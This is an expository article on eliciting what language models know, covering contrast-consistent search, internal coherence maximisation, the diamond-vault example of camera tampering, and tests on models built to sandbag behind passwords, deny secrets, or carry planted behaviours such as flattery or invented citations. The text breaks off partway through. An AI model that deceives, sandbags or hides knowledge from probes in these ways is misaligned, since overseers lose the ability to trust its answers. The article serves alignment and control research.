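# Testing Knowledge Elicitation on Adversarial Models: Alignment or Control Research?

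## Eliciting what a model knows without labels

Knowledge elicitation means trying to find out what an AI model takes to be true by training it, prompting it or reading its internal states. Most of the work concerns language models, which learn to predict the next word from a very large body of text and which people then use to answer questions. Elicitation is only a convenience when people already know the answer, so researchers study it for questions where a model may have worked out the answer but nobody can check it. Some researchers now test elicitation methods on models deliberately built to hide or misreport what they know, and they disagree about what kind of research these tests are.

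Asking a model a question can fail to reveal what it knows, even when nobody has built the model to mislead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A model that learns to imitate human writing picks up common misconceptions, and if human raters reward answers that look right, the model can learn to give answers whose errors the raters cannot detect. Both problems come from the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so a larger model will probably have them too. Yet keeping track of the truth is useful for predicting text, so a model may well represent it internally even when its output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from EleutherAI, a research group that has built on this work, adds that asking is most dangerous with models that have learned deceptive behaviour, whether through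 deliberate training or spontaneously.

Burns and colleagues need "know" only in a modest sense. A model knows the answers to a set of questions if someone with the correct answers could use them to train a probe that gets such questions right. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, as input. The hard part is finding the same information without the correct answers.

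### Two reporters that fit the same data

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and devices. Its core is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

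Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken it, and people would approve of that footage. But the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

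The natural way to train a reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping that it will also answer correctly in complicated cases. However, two quite different reporters would pass this training.

The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" uses little of that representation. It predicts what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude, and outputs that conclusion.

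In every training case the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters, the translator and the simulator, give identical answers and have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). The data therefore don't favour the translator. If some human labels were wrong, the data would favour the simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes. The two reporters differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

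More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because they want a training method that works even in the worst case. Collecting more labels of the same sort does not help, because the two reporters agree on every label that people can vouch for. Unsupervised elicitation is knowledge elicitation that uses no externally supplied correct answers. It is attractive because a training signal that never includes human judgement at least does not directly reward copying it.

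### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), the first of the two methods considered here. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. A probe that tracks truth must satisfy this constraint, and Burns and colleagues expected that few other features inside a model would.

The procedure starts with a list of yes-no questions without answers. The experimenter turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair, which is two texts that are identical except that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The experimenter then runs the model on both texts and records its activations.

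One member of each pair is true and the other false, which is the difference of interest. The two also differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and this difference is large and useless. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and do the same for the "No" activations, so that the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights of the probe, never those of the model, to make the following loss small on average over all pairs:

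loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make it zero. The second term, the confidence loss, is there to prevent that, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. Other pairs of values show what training pushes towards:

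| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which counts as "Yes" because it is above one half.

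The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the answer key and kept the better one. They also sketch a way to choose between the readings without labels.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for bias towards one answer, reached 67.2%. These averages exclude a sixth model because it had trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS failed to recover a good deal of what the activations contain. But it drew attention because it did better than guessing at all using only unlabelled activations.

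The CCS loss does not refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation would make the loss just as small. "A person would believe this" is such a property, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. The human simulator therefore fits CCS as well as the direct translator does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure on which CCS relies.

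### Internal coherence maximization

The second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to labels instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) call it internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It takes a set of unlabelled claims, searches for the assignment of "True" and "False" that is most coherent according to the model's probabilities, and then trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on those labels.

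"Hangs together" has two parts. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. To compute it, one prompts the model with the other claims and their labels, takes the log probability it gives to the label in question, and sums these values over the whole set. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model can pick up from examples.

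A set of labels that are all "True" would also be easy to predict. Logical consistency is there to exclude it, through very simple rules: two different answers to one sum cannot both be right, and response A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The score of a labelling D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where P is mutual predictability, I counts the contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between them.

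Wen and colleagues give a small example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The rules require one claim in each opposing pair to be labelled true. Labelling the second and fourth claims true satisfies them, but so does labelling the first and third true. ICM uses the model's probabilities to choose between these labellings, since a model trained on human text assigns higher probability to honesty and correct code being the harmless options. This fills the gap left by CCS, but it requires trusting the model's own leanings.

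A set of realistic size has too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to a few claims, typically eight. Then it picks a claim, assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the current set, repairs any contradictions the new label causes, and compares the score before and after. It keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has about a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps. Accepting some lower scores early keeps the search from settling on a poor labelling too soon. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled and correct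 them.

On three standard benchmarks, the fine-tuned models came close to or exceeded models trained on external labels. On GSM8K, which here involves judging solutions to school mathematics problems, ICM reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on the answer key. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM reached 68.0%, while training on ordinary human labels reached 65.5%. CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53% on these benchmarks, respectively. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers during further training, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A production reward model from Anthropic, where most of them work, gave this assistant an average score level with that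 of an assistant trained on human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

They report that they first found the results "too good to be true" and repeated the runs with the labels stripped from the files. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up from January 2026, makes the results less impressive. It found that showing the model examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Even randomly labelled examples show the model the task and the answer format, so much of the improvement over a bare question doesn't require a search for coherent labels. The follow-up also warns that some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA might be due to leakage.

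Wen and colleagues also built a case in which ICM fails. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, then gave ICM pairs of poems to compare. It did no better than guessing. ICM can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the material, and an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun is not part of what the model has learned about good poetry.

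### What a benchmark score leaves open

Computing these scores requires an answer key. Alpaca's key is a majority vote among four people, so a perfect human simulator would get full marks. A competent person can verify the GSM8K answers, so the simulator and the translator agree on them. TruthfulQA is a little harder for the simulator because many people share the misconceptions it tests, but a model that imitated a well-informed person would still pass.

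One experiment does separate the truth from human judgement. Wen and colleagues gave the model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own statements. Human annotators got 60% right and ICM about 80%, so the model was not simply reproducing the guesses that annotators would make. This is evidence that label-free methods can go beyond human judgement. But people do badly on this task because they guess poorly. The worry in the vault example is that people confidently share a false belief, and the model represents that belief as clearly as it represents the truth. The January 2026 follow-up acknowledges that its simple techniques may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

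Ordinary benchmarks are also simpler than the problems that elicitation is meant to solve. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three differences. In ordinary benchmarks, nothing in the data is more salient to the model than truth. True and false examples are about equally common, whereas someone looking for malicious code will mostly see harmless code. Every question also has a definite answer that the model can give. None of the methods tested did reliably well on datasets built without these properties.

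A user would have trouble noticing such a failure. A method that has picked up the wrong feature gets a bad score on a benchmark, but on questions that nobody can answer, it produces a confident list of labels that looks like any other. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of using elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where the method's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". Anyone who wants to trust a method on such questions first has to provoke the failure on questions with known answers.

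### Hard data and hard models

A tester can do that by changing the data or by changing the model.

Canavan and colleagues changed the data. In one of their tests, the prompt for a mathematics problem says that a character agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The model is an ordinary pretrained one, and nobody has given it a reason to hide anything. If the method fails, it has picked out which solution the character agrees with instead of which is correct. Canavan and colleagues state that their work does not cover scheming AI systems, which pretend to be aligned in order to pursue other goals and might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

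A tester can make elicitation difficult by changing the model while keeping the same questions, which may even be easy. The tester trains or instructs the model to hide or misreport what it knows, then runs the elicitation method on this adversarial model. Because the tester knows the right answers and has evidence from before the training that the model knew them too, the test can show whether the method recovers them.

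Good results on hard data would not show how well a method works on an adversarial model. In the four-claim example, two opposite labellings obeyed all the rules, and only the model's probabilities decided between them. Someone could train a model so that its probabilities favour the false labelling. ICM would then give the false labels a high score, because they would be consistent with one another and each would be predictable from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes the success of ICM and related methods to the pretrained model being the best available approximation to the process that generated its data. We can no longer assume this of a model that has been trained to misreport.

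CCS might do better, because it reads activations rather than answers. Burns and colleagues imagine an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying, and suggest that a probe might find the truth in its activations even when its messages are false. They lacked a suitable setup to test this, but recommended it to others as a good stress test. Their closest experiment put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This made little difference for most models. For one model, the accuracy of its ordinary answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed about the same, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. But a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model, and the result is weak evidence about lying.

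One test of ICM is easy to mistake for a test on an adversarial model. Wen and colleagues started the search from eight labels that were all wrong and saw only a moderate drop in accuracy. The search could later correct those labels using the probabilities of a model that had not been made adversarial. In its research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks about the harder case, whether the method can "train away adversarial, misaligned initialization". Such a test starts training from an adversarial model and checks whether training makes it truthful.

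AISI lists that question under supervising advanced AI where human labels are no longer available. On the same page, it also calls for models trained to resist correction, but under the heading of preventing AI systems from sabotaging research. The two requests involve similar models but belong to different programmes of work.

Alignment research, in roughly the sense used in AISI's *The Alignment Project*, tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, while control research tries to prevent serious harm even if the systems try to cause it. Is a researcher doing alignment or control research when they build a model to resist elicitation and then test whether a method can still get the truth out of it?

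## Tests that make the data misleading

An elicitation method may fail on an adversarial model because of how the model was trained, or because the method fails on ordinary models too. To see how easily these methods fail on ordinary models, researchers have made the data misleading without changing the model.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used this kind of test in 2023, when many people had high hopes for CCS, the probe trained without labels. In a forum thread about the paper, *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge*, one commenter recalled that people had often called CCS one of the biggest recent advances in alignment, and knew of dozens of people who wanted to start working on it.

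### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave models film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. They then trained CCS probes and tried two standard ways of grouping data without labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into clusters. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods classified the original reviews well. With the random words added, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes had sorted the reviews by the added word, and some of the probes did so perfectly. The result for each probe depended on the random values from which its training started.

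The CCS loss permits this. If a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every review with "Shed", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every review with "Banana", both terms of the loss are zero. The proof that arbitrary features fit the loss uses probes of this kind, but it shows only that they exist. Which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees it will track knowledge.

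A reader in *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge* objected that a probe for "Banana" should have a high loss, since both texts in a contrast pair contain the same word and the probe would give them the same probability. This is true of a probe that detects only the word. But the probe in the proof responds to the combination of the word and the answer, so the model's activations must represent that combination in a form that a simple probe can use.

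Real data would not have "Banana" added to it, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the review. With an instruction-tuned model, one trained further to follow requests, the effect appeared only when Alice stated her view more emphatically and repeated it several times.

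Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than what Alice believed. A further experiment avoids this problem. Alice answered a few example questions about the topic of a text, always wrongly when the topic was a company, because she "doesn't like capitalism". On new texts about companies, where she had not yet given an answer, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, so there is evidence for simulated beliefs, but it is weaker than the evidence for plain distraction.

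Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same trouble, even if those methods look for more elaborate kinds of consistency. Predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which treats training formally. They say that a natural but unwanted way for a model to generalise is to give the answers that people would judge true, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

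Separating a model's knowledge from a character's also requires defining the model's knowledge. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a working definition in which a model's "default belief" is the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They then test whether eight earlier probes can recover that belief while the model plays a character who denies the facts. The definition is practical, but the experimenters keep only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so applying it their way requires an answer key.

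### The 2026 tests

Canavan and colleagues wanted distractions closer to those in real data. They used the pretrained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model family. Each method had to classify a claim as true or false without any written reasoning first.

They compared unsupervised elicitation with easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The easy questions here asked only whether one number was larger than another.

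| Method | Where the judgement comes from | Correct labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The model's preference between the two answers to the bare question | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The same, after examples that the model labelled in an earlier round | None |
| CCS probe | Consistency between the two texts of a contrast pair | None |
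| PCA probe | The direction along which contrast pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trained on the number comparisons | Easy questions only |
| CCS plus easy-to-hard | One probe trained on both objectives | Easy questions only |
| Ensembles | A weighted sum of many random probes or PCA directions | None, or easy questions only |

Randomly chosen probes served as a floor, and probes and prompts with correct labels from the hard task served as a ceiling. Bootstrapping replaced ICM, the search for coherent labels, because earlier work by the same group had found bootstrapping about as accurate with much less compute.

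### Features more salient than truth

In the mathematics test, an unsure user reports that a professor agrees with a randomly chosen solution. This is a sycophancy cue, because models tend to agree with opinions in the prompt. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

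Canavan and colleagues also tested distractions that were already in the data. Each political statement in the LIAR dataset has two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, the methods' labels followed political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA directions still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. On a set of comments from news sites, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting picked up toxicity at least as strongly as sexual explicitness.

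They propose that the methods find whatever is most salient to the model. This fits the results, but they infer salience largely from which feature the methods pick up, so users cannot yet use the explanation to predict which datasets are safe. For example, a user could not have guessed from first principles that the PCA ensembles would resist political leaning but fail on toxicity.

### Unbalanced training sets

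In a search for malicious code, the training set may contain no malicious examples. CCS in particular is likely to have trouble with this because it subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between true and false.

Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so even with a good value, a user still doesn't know which score should separate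 safe sequences from malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The imbalance cannot hurt this probe because it trains only on the number comparisons. But it reached only 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS could reach 0.75 if half of the training examples were malicious.

Canavan and colleagues report that results were low even on balanced data, partly because features such as answer length interfered with the methods. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method might gain some of its score by detecting which model wrote the commands.

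On mathematics, the results only partly matched the theory. Training sets with only correct solutions made CCS and PCA significantly worse, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, both did about as well as on balanced data or better, although subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth there too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. They also used the answer key to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". The results therefore show that the probes separated right from wrong solutions, but a user without a key would still have had to work out which group was which.

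### Questions without a definite answer

A good method should give middling scores to questions that are too hard for the model and to questions that have no correct answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and ran the methods on the larger model.

They measured "relative confidence", which asks how much of the spread in the scores comes from the mathematics. Write G for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, μ for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. Then

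relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of a mixture that draws equally from both sets. Some invented scores show how the measure behaves:

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 1.1, half 0.9 | Half −0.9, half −1.1 | About 0.5% |

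The first row shows the ideal result, with confident answers on mathematics and none on politics. In the second row, the method's answers are equally confident on both. In the last row, the method has mainly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS largely separated the two datasets, as in the last row. Bootstrapped prompting was closer to the second row. According to the post by Canavan and colleagues, it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

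### Failures that give no warning

Without labels, a user of these methods would have received a list of political leanings presented as factual correctness, with no sign of the error. Distrusting low-confidence answers would not reliably prevent this, because confidence scores can be just as high for political value judgements, which have no correct answer.

The same group ran into this problem with ICM itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes their attempt to reproduce ICM on the Alpaca dataset with the published settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. Without an answer key, a researcher could not tell that accuracy had peaked and so would not know to stop the search there.

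Canavan and colleagues hoped that ensembles, or a mix of unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, would help. Both helped sometimes but not reliably, and choosing the right remedy for a dataset would again require labels.

Their results do not rule out better methods. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the full version of ICM, which ends in fine-tuning, remains untested on this data. They suggest correcting imbalance by roughly labeling the training set and then resampling it, but they did not try this. Some of the data is artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and politics. They tested only two sizes of one model family, so we cannot tell from their results how well much stronger models would do.

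### Failure without an adversary

None of this required a model that resists. The malicious commands came from a different model, GPT-4o mini, which researchers had instructed to attack in an earlier control evaluation. Control evaluations test whether safeguards hold against a model made to act against its developers. Llama only had to judge the commands. Canavan and colleagues leave scheming models aside, so their work belongs to the study of how to get true answers from a cooperative or indifferent model, even though some of their data came from a control evaluation.

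A method that scores low on an adversarial model might have scored just as low before anyone trained the model to mislead. The tester therefore needs to run the same method on the same questions with the original model. Only the difference between the two scores can count as an effect of the adversarial training.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that even a large difference can be misleading. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reward training, Gemma-2-9B gave the rival a false answer in every trial evaluated. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. This score could mislead readers into concluding that the model had learned to hide the truth.

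But with an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, so the training data cannot show which one the probe has learned. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that had learned the answer the game calls for would rank the truth backwards even if the activations still clearly encoded it. They did encode it, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. That probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from conversations with rivals, and it may just have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that earlier probe failures had this cause, but the experiment shows that a poor choice of training data can make a probe fail in the same way that concealment would.

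It remains unclear what an adversarial model adds to these difficulties. The professor's answer was random and unrelated to the method under test, whereas training a model to mislead could make a particular falsehood salient on every question. The training could also change only the model's outputs and leave the truth as easy to read from its activations as before. An adversarial model might then be an easier test for a probe than an honest model with a professor in the prompt.

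## Tests on models trained to hide or misreport what they know

How much harder an adversarial model makes elicitation depends on its training. Some models answer falsely by a fixed rule whenever a certain cue appears, no matter who asks or how. Others use secret information in their work but deny having it when questioned. The most difficult kind would adapt its deception to the elicitation method being used. The distinction matters because people worry most about scheming models, which would presumably adapt in this way, while nearly all the models built for testing are of the first two kinds.

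### A habit of answering falsely

An early test used "quirky" language models, which make systematic errors whenever the prompt contains a cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models separately on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 quirky models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice", but follows a rule that produces plausible mistakes when the name is "Bob". Under Bob's rule for the addition set, a sum counts as correct only when its first digit is one too high, so the model affirms that 45 + 22 = 77 and denies that 45 + 22 = 67.

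The elicitor could read the model's activations and had the correct answers to questions asked in Alice's name. Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of probe on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. As in Jayabahu's game with the secret bit, a probe could have learned to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. In the middle layers of the quirky models, the probes' predictions mostly matched the correct answer.

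To put a number on this, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, and a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts sets the floor. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to what an elicitor would face, with trusted answers only for easy questions and a model that misreports on hard ones. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

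The unsupervised probes did less well:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested (needs labels) |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows that training on the hard, untrusted questions as well made CCS and PCA much worse, even though being able to use unlabelled questions is supposed to be the advantage of unsupervised elicitation. Both methods were also sensitive to wording. When the experimenters replaced the single question format with a mixture of at least ten, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the supervised probe's share only fell from 87% to 83%. However, CCS and PCA rarely followed the model's false answers. Supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers, so anyone using them has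 to choose the layer carefully.

The fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's output without making the truth much harder to read from its activations. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 even in the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Mallen and colleagues could also flag Bob's prompts as unusual, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, using a detector trained only on Alice's easy questions.

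This is good evidence that a model can answer falsely while its activations still carry the right answer. But it only covers habitual false answers, because the training never rewarded the model for hiding the truth from a probe, and the same name triggered the same kind of mistake every time.

### Abilities behind a password

Researchers who study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, have a related problem. They want to know what the model can actually do. On a multiple-choice test, this is nearly the same as knowledge elicitation, but the two differ in general because being able to write a program is different from believing a statement.

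Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions. The elicitor could fine-tune the model but did not have the password. Elicitation succeeded if the model became as accurate without the password as it was with it.

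Fine-tuning on just one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn less from a single letter than from a worked solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in others, and fine-tuning could even unlock abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password.

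The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far short of their real ability, however many examples there were. This is a concern for eliciting knowledge that exceeds human knowledge, because the only demonstrations available would be weak. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of giving demonstrations. This worked for programming if the locked model was already producing some decent answers. In mathematics, the weak model it imitated rarely found a solution, so there were too few correct answers to reward.

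*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with "circuit-broken" ones, which are harder to unlock because their internal representations also differ when the password is missing. It tested prompting, fine-tuning, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, and steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. The 2024 finding that a little fine-tuning can recover much of a hidden ability still held, but testing only ordinary locked models would have overstated how well prompting works.

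Researchers still use these models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests an activation-based method on eleven password-locked models, among others, and treats circuit-broken models as the limit of what the method can handle. For the password-locked models, the method takes its reference from activations recorded with the password present. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects to using the password, because an evaluator who knows it has no need for elicitation. It instead supplies the opening words of the model's reply and uses the behaviour that follows as a stand-in for honest behaviour. Fine-tuning also needs help, in the form of good answers, so the usefulness of each result depends partly on whether a real evaluator could expect to have the help it relied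 on.

A password lock is also a habit, in which the model holds back whenever the password is missing. It holds back in the same way whether the elicitor is prompting it or reading its activations.

### Secrets that a model denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first gives hints about a secret word. The second follows an instruction given in encoded form. The third gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had the information. The third, for example, had to answer questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender, which the questions did not reveal.

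A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret after a single exchange, given the type of secret to look for. It chose between two options for the user's gender, so chance accuracy was 50%. For the encoded instruction, it had five guesses.

The model mostly gave denials when asked directly. The best methods created situations where its training to deny applied less well. In one, the auditor wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let the model complete it. In another, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on gender. Almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly, although the model's hints in ordinary play could reveal it.

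Methods that read activations helped in most settings, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model must represent a secret to use it, but not to refuse a question about it. If the model refuses without retrieving the answer, a probe may find little in the activations at that moment. This matters for the hope that probes can reveal what a model knows even when it lies.

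An earlier version of the same work had made these methods look better, partly because of how the test model was trained. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* that both prompting and reading the activations were effective at finding the secret word. In a footnote to the later paper, Cywiński and colleagues explain that the training data for two of the models in the previous draft was so narrow that their activations were always biased towards the secret. This made reading them "unrealistically effective" for the secret-word model. The advantage shrank when they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

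### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, was built to find out how much such details matter. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some secretly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others invent citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

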